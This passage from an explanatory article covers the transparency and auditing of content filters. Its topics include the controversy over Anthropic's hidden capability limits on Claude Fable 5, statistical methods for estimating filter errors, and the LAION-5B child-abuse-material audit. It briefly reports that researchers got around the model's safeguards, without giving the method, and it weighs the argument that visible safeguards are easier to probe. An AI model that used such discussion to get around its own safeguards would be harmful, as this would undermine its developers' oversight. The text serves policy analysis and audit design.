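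Trujillo and colleagues found problems in every platform's data, but a few platforms did much better than others. Facebook's two counts nearly matched, and LinkedIn submitted records every day. The database is much better than no disclosure, since the discrepancies are visible only because platforms must now publish both sets of figures.

### Refusals, altered answers and rerouting

Chatbot answers need different treatment from posts, because the filter acts on an answer written for one person. If someone asks which cleaning products they must never mix and the chatbot refuses to answer, they know to look elsewhere. If a filter silently cuts the answer after two of the four dangerous pairs, they may think the other two are safe. If a weaker model answers instead, it may list all four pairs or miss one, and the user can judge its answer better if they know which model wrote it.

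When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it told users how it treated some requests but not others. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities by training on its answers. An older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered these requests instead, and Anthropic told users each time. The company had deliberately set the classifiers to catch some harmless requests, and expected them to reroute requests in fewer than 5% of sessions.

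Anthropic treated requests about building advanced language models differently. The original system card, a document on the model's safety, described safeguards that would "not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Anthropic could change the user's prompt, steer the model's internal activity or slightly adjust its weights.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers still objected within hours. Their main complaint was that a tool should either do what a user asks or say that it won't. A user who received a poor answer couldn't know whether the model had reached its limit or Anthropic had weakened it, and could have the same doubt about many requests the safeguard never affected.

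Anthropic reversed the policy the next day and apologised. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company explained that people can probe visible safeguards, so making them robust takes time. It said it could aim hidden safeguards more narrowly and release the model quickly with very few false positives. It now considered hiding them the wrong trade-off and promised to send flagged requests visibly to Opus 4.8. A spokesperson told Goldman that the change might mean more false positives for users while the company refined the classifiers.

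According to Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026), users of Anthropic's apps now see which model handled their request. When developers connect their own software to Claude, a refused request fails by default instead of being rerouted, and the response gives a category for the refusal. If developers choose rerouting, the response records it. The card's list of changes also notes that Anthropic replaced its description of the earlier safeguards, so readers can tell that the passage changed, but they need a copy such as Willison's to see the original wording.

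Disclosure also lets people measure a safeguard's effect. On Terminal-Bench, a test of programming tasks, Fable 5 scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards. Anthropic could report that 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts triggered a safeguard and continued with Opus 4.8. An outsider testing a secretly weakened model would have mistaken the safeguard's effect for a lack of ability. The result also suggests that some kinds of work trigger safeguards much more often than the average of under 5% of sessions.

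Anthropic kept the notices when it made the filter stricter. The US government had restricted access to the model on 12 June after researchers at Amazon found a way around its safeguards. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a new classifier that blocks this technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless coding and debugging requests. Users can at least see when this happens and report it.

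Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and its successor Fable 5.1, explains that when a filter reroutes a flagged request to a weaker model, the answer carries that model's name. The conversation stays with the weaker model until the user switches back. If the user has turned rerouting off, a flagged request pauses the conversation instead. The filter also checks files, search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats, so something the user never typed can trigger a switch. A notice that names only the new model wouldn't help the user find the cause.

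University of Chicago researchers studied the policies of 14 AI tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about how these tools moderate content. Users said the filters usually stopped obviously malicious content, but they also described generic explanations, slow appeals and identical requests that got different results. People with complaints are more likely to post, so the study can't show how common these problems are. The researchers recommend more useful explanations and, where possible, warnings instead of blocks.

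### The case for silence

Anthropic's original reasoning still has some merit, since visible safeguards are easier to probe. Social media platforms face a similar problem with spammers. If a platform tells spammers about every removal, they can reword the message or open a new account straight away, but if it quietly hides their posts, they may keep posting without realising that nobody sees them.

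The DSA doesn't require platforms to give a statement of reasons when they restrict deceptive commercial content posted in bulk. The exception is narrow because ordinary authors can't appeal a restriction they don't know about. Secrecy also offers limited protection against determined attackers, who can look for a hidden post from a second account or compare a chatbot's answer with another model's.

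A notice to the audience can spread what the platform was trying to contain. If readers learn from a placeholder that a post contained a named person's home address, some will search for a copy. A vague notice reduces this risk, and for some posts the safest choice is to tell only the author.

Notices can also expose victims to retaliation, for example if the explanation reveals who reported a violent former partner. The DSA therefore lets platforms identify the person who reported a post only where this is strictly necessary. Even without a name, a detailed reason can reveal who complained if only one person could have recognised themselves in the post. In such cases the platform can tell the post's author which rule it applied and how to appeal, and share the details of the complaint only with the reviewer.

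## What auditors can check after filtering

A notice about one removal lets one person respond to it, but auditors have to judge a filter by everything it did. Whether they work for the developer, a regulator or a university, they need to know how much the filter removed, why, how often it was wrong, whose text it removed and what it missed. How much of this they can find out depends on what data the developer kept.

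| Question | Surviving text only | Counts of removals | Random sample of flagged items | Full quarantine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How much did the filter remove? | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Why? | No | By category, at most | For the sample, with the filter's log | Yes, with the filter's log |
| How often was it wrong? | No | No | Estimate | Yes, if people review the items |
| Whose text did it remove? | No | If the developer counted by group | Estimate | Yes |
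| What did it miss? | Rough estimate | No | No | Better estimate, with the surviving text |

A sample of the removed content is useful only if someone drew it at random before deleting the rest, because a developer who picks the examples afterwards can make a bad filter look good.

### Reviewing flagged and unflagged items

In the earlier example of 100,000 documents, a random sample of 400 flagged items gave a good estimate of the filter's overall precision, but only about 100 of them concerned topic B. An auditor who wants to compare topics can instead take 200 flagged documents from each, a method called stratified sampling. This lowers the margin of error for topic B from 4.7 to 3.3 percentage points and raises it for topic A from 4.4 to 5.4.

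To get the overall precision from such a sample, the auditor has to weight each topic by its number of flagged documents:

(4,374 × 0.185 + 1,476 × 0.061) / 5,850 ≈ 0.154

A plain average of the two precisions would give 12.3%, which is too low because three quarters of the flagged documents concern topic A.

Stratified sampling matters most for small groups. For *Quality at a Glance* (2021), reviewers read up to 100 sentences in each language of OSCAR, a large multilingual web corpus. The Haitian Creole part contained ten sentences, seven of which weren't language. A single random sample of the whole corpus would almost certainly have included none of them.

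Harmful documents that the filter missed are much harder to count by reading, since they make up only 100 of the 94,150 surviving documents. Suppose 60 of the 100 are among the 5,000 documents that scored just below the threshold. An auditor who reads 1,000 of those will find about 12 harmful ones and estimate that the group contains 60, give or take about 30.

The other 40 are scattered among 89,150 documents, and an auditor who reads 1,000 of those will probably find none. By a common rule of thumb, if a random sample of *n* items contains no harmful ones, the true share could still be as high as 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After reading 2,000 documents in total, the auditor therefore still can't rule out about 267 misses in the larger group (3/1,000 × 89,150), which is more than six times the real number.

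### Estimating misses from two filters

A second filter can help auditors by letting them apply a method ecologists use to count fish. Ecologists mark the fish in one catch, release them, and check what share of the next catch is marked.

Suppose an auditor runs filters A and B on the same original data. Reviewers read everything the filters flag and confirm 900 harmful items from A, 800 from B and 720 that both filters flagged. Filter A therefore caught 720 of B's 800 items, or 90%. If the filters err independently, A also caught 90% of all the harmful items, so the total is

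N = n_A × n_B / n_AB = 900 × 800 / 720 = 1,000

The two filters together found 900 + 800 − 720 = 980 harmful items, which means that about 20 escaped both.

Independence means that B is no more likely to miss an item that A missed than any other item. This often fails because filters tend to rely on the same words. Suppose there are really 1,500 harmful items. A thousand contain slurs or other obvious words, and neither filter catches any of the other 500. The reviewers would confirm the same 900, 800 and 720, so the estimate would still be 1,000, which is a third too low. Auditors could not detect the error from these figures. Such shared misses are plausible, since all five commercial services that Hartmann and colleagues tested had trouble with hate speech that avoids slurs.

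Filters that specialise in different kinds of content cause the opposite error, an overestimate. Suppose 500 harmful items contain slurs and 500 are veiled insults. Filter A catches 90% of the slurs and 10% of the veiled insults, and filter B does the reverse. Each catches 500 items, but they have only 90 in common, so the estimate is 500 × 500 / 90, or about 2,778, when the true total is 1,000. The auditor can correct this by estimating each kind separately, which gives 450 × 50 / 45 = 500 both times.

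Splitting the data this way doesn't help with items that neither filter can catch, because those items produce no overlap. If the two filters are similar, it is safest to treat the result as a minimum. Statistics on how often they agree can't settle whether the result is too low, because two filters can agree by missing the same items.

### Child abuse material in LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes a public dataset of 5.85 billion links to web images, each with a caption. The non-profit organisation LAION tried to filter out illegal images but deliberately kept offensive ones. It published each link with a classifier's estimate, from 0 to 1, of how likely the image was to be "not safe for work", and left users to decide what to include. The classifier flagged about 3% of the images. Developers used parts of the dataset to train Stable Diffusion, a popular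 image generator.

In September 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory began checking the dataset for child sexual abuse material. He used PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's fingerprint, or hash, with those of known abuse images. Thiel recalls in the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023) that the service accepted about five queries a second by default. Checking every link at that rate would have taken 37 years, so he started with samples that were likely to contain such material based on their captions and LAION's own scores.

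LAION had also published a mathematical representation of each image, which let Thiel search for similar ones. According to MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse*, 27 matches in one segment of the dataset led to 2,773 similar images. Of these, 1,954 were still online, and 88 of those were new matches. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can legally view such images, checked the results. The Stanford researchers never looked at the images, according to the Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse*.

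*Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (Thiel, 2023) presented the results that December. According to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual* (2023), Thiel had found 3,226 suspected images, and outside experts confirmed 1,008 of them. In his report, he calls this a significant undercount. About 30% of the links he checked were dead, and lists of known images are incomplete. He also began the search partly from images that LAION's classifier had given high scores, so he was less likely to find images that the classifier had misjudged. His "gut feeling" was that the real number could be two to five times as high.

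The published scores made the audit practical, but they did not justify keeping the links, because a warning label on a link to an image of a child being abused does not protect the child. LAION withdrew the dataset on 19 December (LAION, 2023).

Removing the links created a new problem because many people had copies of the original dataset. Thiel pointed out that anyone could compare the old and new versions to get a list of what LAION had removed. An itemised record of removals is normally an auditor's best evidence, but this one would have helped people find illegal images.

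LAION (2024) found a partial solution. Child protection organisations supplied more than 16 million hashes of known material, and Thiel supplied about 3,000 more. LAION had computed hashes of its own images in early 2023 to stop anyone from swapping the pictures behind the links, so it could compare the lists without opening any links. It found 2,236 matches and removed them along with about 65 million other links that had a very high safety score and suspicious words in the text. Only about one removed link in 29,000 was a match, so comparing the two versions no longer reveals which links are illegal. However, the dataset also lost tens of millions of links that matched no known abuse image.

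LAION calls 2,236 links an upper bound and believes that many of them were dead, but the figure is an upper bound only for images that LAION's partners already knew about. The lists overlap, which allows a rough two-filter estimate. The Canadian centre's hashes matched 1,129 links and Thiel's matched 1,714, with about 615 in common, so the estimated total is 1,129 × 1,714 / 615, or about 3,100. The two lists weren't independent, since Thiel had relied on the Canadian centre's information, which would tend to make the estimate too low. The estimate also can't account for images that nobody had reported.

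Thiel could do all this only because LAION had published its dataset. He suspects that closed datasets have the same problem to varying degrees, but outsiders cannot check.

### Running a new filter on the original data

An auditor with the original data can also test a replacement filter by reading only documents on which the old and new filters disagree. In the earlier example, the new filter would have kept 2,000 documents that the old one deleted. Without those documents, the difference between the two filters' error counts was uncertain by 4,000 errors. If the auditor reads 400 of them, chosen at random, that uncertainty shrinks to about 400 errors.

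If the original data are gone, a written description of the filter is a poor substitute. In *RedPajama*, Weber, Fu and colleagues (2024) tried to rebuild the training data of Meta's first LLaMA model from the company's report, which described each of the seven sources in about a paragraph. Meta didn't say which web snapshots it had used or give details of the classifier that removed low-quality pages. The team chose its own snapshots, trained its own classifier and picked a threshold that left about the right amount of text. The larger of its two models scored 4.1 points below Meta's on one set of tests. The team blames this partly on details missing from the report and partly on the less precise arithmetic its older chips required.

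Weber and colleagues kept nearly everything in their second dataset, RedPajama-V2, which contains 113 billion web documents. Many of the documents come with 46 measurements. One counts the words that appear on the blocklist used for C4, and another shows whether the website is on UT1, a public list of sites sorted by theme. Anyone can therefore recreate C4's filter or try a different one on the same text.

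The team did this with small models. It removed near-duplicates from one web snapshot, then made two filtered versions, one using C4's rules and the other using rules from DeepMind's Gopher model. The models had similar average scores on standard tests, 36.8 and 37.6. But on a broad collection of text, perplexity was 56.9 with C4's rules and 34.5 with Gopher's, where a higher number means the model is worse at predicting what comes next. Someone with only the C4 version could not have discovered this difference.

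Later teams have used these measurements. *The Lucie-7B LLM and the Lucie Training Dataset* (2025) deleted documents from websites that RedPajama had tagged using UT1. It also applied C4's rule against documents containing toxic words, though earlier audits had shown that this rule tends to remove some groups' writing more than others'. Publishing the scores doesn't prevent such filtering, but the documents remain in RedPajama for anyone who wants to filter them differently.

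### Other datasets published with scores

Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus*, took the same approach with a new version of OSCAR. They call their labels "non-destructive filters" and argue that filters can be stricter when they label text instead of deleting it, because users can refine the labels later. The label for adult content came from UT1, a list that schools use to control internet access, which had about 3.7 million entries for adult sites. Abadji and colleagues found that the list included LGBTQI+ sites and missed some adult ones. *GlotCC* (2024), a corpus for minority languages, also lets users decide whether to remove adult content, mainly because of UT1's false positives.

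*Tucano 2 Cool* (Corrêa, Sen and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to a quarantine. The team had a language model rate 700,000 Portuguese documents for toxicity on a five-point scale, then used the ratings to train a smaller classifier for the whole corpus. They put the 2.9 million documents that scored above 3 in a separate subset called "excluded" and the other 372 million in the main one, with each document's score attached.

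An auditor could measure the classifier's false positives by reading a sample of the excluded subset, and its misses by reading documents from the main one. Both checks are worthwhile because the classifier's F1 was only 0.70 when the team reduced its task to a choice between two categories. But the excluded subset doesn't contain everything the team removed, because an earlier step dropped pages from blocklisted websites, and those are in neither subset. The excluded subset is also public, whereas a true quarantine would restrict access.

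Other recent projects keep scores for quality, not safety. *DenseOn with the LateOn* (2026) describes search models whose developers published all 1.4 billion title-text pairs they had collected, though only 48% passed their filters. Filtering happens when training starts, so a later user can change a threshold without rescoring the pairs. *Manacá-1B* (2026), a model for Brazilian Portuguese, keeps each document's source and quality score so that people can check the mix of documents afterwards. *Essential-Web v1.0* has a label for pages that lost some of their content during collection.

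### What developers disclose

Few developers of leading models publish anything comparable. In a 2025 article about their experiment, O'Brien and colleagues observed that some companies report filtering their training data for safety, but that none describes its method, how much it removed, or how this affected the model's abilities. Reflection's November 2026 report on Beam left out much of this information too.

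O'Brien and colleagues suggest that companies keep quiet about their filters to protect trade secrets and avoid copyright lawsuits. Safety is another reason. The team could be fairly open about its own filter because the filter targeted biology that isn't dangerous in itself. A word list that picked out dangerous documents might tell an attacker what to search for. That is a good reason to withhold the list, but companies could still publish the number of documents it removed.

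Developers of some open models do publish such numbers. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that an early round of filtering reduced 252.6 billion web documents to 38.7 billion. One step, which removed pages with banned words in their web addresses, took out roughly 1%, or about 2.5 billion documents. Auditors can't tell from the percentage alone how many of those were harmless. *FLUX* (2026), which describes another way of preparing web text, lists the removals for each filter. A rule against very short documents removed about nine million, while two rules that matched particular strings in web addresses removed 343 and 396.

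An auditor can use such a table to decide where to look first. The rule that removed nine million documents is best checked by sampling, but a reviewer could read everything the two small rules removed in about 25 hours, at two minutes per document.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the CADE Project's *EU issues guidance on public summaries of AI training data*. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) gives providers a standard form, which the Commission calls "a common minimal baseline".

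A public summary can make companies easier to compare, and it gives regulators and the public a starting point. But even a complete summary of a dataset can't replace a sample of what the filter removed. The EU requires more of social media platforms, which must record each moderation decision in a public EU database.

### Limits on keeping flagged items

A developer in the United States can't legally quarantine child sexual abuse images for an outside auditor to inspect. Possessing such images, or even searching for them, is a federal crime, as 404 Media explains, and most research institutions have no exemption.

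Privacy law can also require deletion. After speaking to Hamburg's data protection commissioner, LAION said it had to delete the abuse material immediately under Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased in certain circumstances. That right can conflict with an audit even when the material is otherwise lawful. Human Rights Watch sent LAION 399 links to photos that might reveal private information about children. LAION could confirm this for only some of them but removed every link that matched. Keeping the unconfirmed ones as evidence of possible false positives would have meant keeping photos that might expose a child.

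A quarantine can also leak, and a thief would get the dangerous documents already collected instead of having to search for them among the hundreds of millions in an ordinary training corpus. A public label has a similar drawback, since someone looking for the images could search with the same scores Thiel used.

Reading abuse or looking at violent pictures all day can harm reviewers, so auditors should take a sample no larger than they need to answer their question. Hash matching spares people from looking at images already on a list, but someone had to look at each of those images before it was listed.

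Storage is a weaker objection to keeping what filters remove, at least for text. Tucano 2's excluded subset takes up 7.8 gigabytes, less than 1% of the size of the main corpus, and would fit on a cheap memory stick. But reading all 2.9 million documents in it would take nearly 97,000 hours at two minutes each, so even a developer who keeps everything will have to rely on samples.

### Keeping evidence without keeping everything

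Developers can reduce these risks by keeping less information or restricting who sees it. Some of these options are already in use, while others are only proposals.

| Option | What an auditor can check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes | Whether a known item was in the data | In use for abuse images |
| Counts for each filter | How much each step removed | In use, mostly for quality filters |
| Access for registered researchers | The released data and its scores | In use for LAION's cleaned dataset |
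| Sealed access | The flagged items themselves, under supervision | In use for abuse images, proposed for training text |
| Expiry date | Everything until the date, then only the results | Proposed for training data |

A hash is a short code computed from a file. The same file always gives the same code, but the code can't normally be turned back into the file. If a developer published the hashes of the documents it deleted, the author of a web page could check whether that page was among them. An auditor could also use hashes to count how many items two filters both flagged, though reviewers would still have to check whether those items were harmful.

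Ordinary hashes match only exact copies, so a document with a single changed character would no longer match. PhotoDNA's fingerprints still match after small changes to an image. Hashes are also unsafe for short personal details, because someone who suspected that a deleted item was a home address could hash every address in a town and look for a match.

Sealed access keeps the original but controls who can see it. Two researchers at Purdue University have law enforcement status and work in a secure police facility with cameras and a protected network, according to 404 Media. Britain's Internet Watch Foundation has an agreement with prosecutors that lets it view and store abuse images for its work. Stanford's auditors sent their suspected matches to the Canadian centre, which told them which ones were correct, so they learned how accurate their search was without seeing the material.

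A similar arrangement could work for a company's deleted training text. An outside reviewer could read a random sample on the company's premises and publish only the error rates. Thiel has gone further and called for closed training datasets to be open to public audit. Private review would protect trade secrets better, but the public would have to trust the reviewer and believe that the company had handed over all the quarantined text. Publishing the number of items removed would help show that the handover was complete, because the reviewer could check it against the number stored.

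An expiry date for flagged text would limit how long the risk of keeping it lasts. A developer might keep the text for a year, have reviewers read a stratified sample, and then delete the text while keeping the counts, hashes and results. After that, nobody could test a more lenient filter on the deleted documents or correct a reviewer's mistake. The expiry date should therefore fall after the developer has chosen its next filter, and the developer would need to announce the date early enough for outside auditors to request access.
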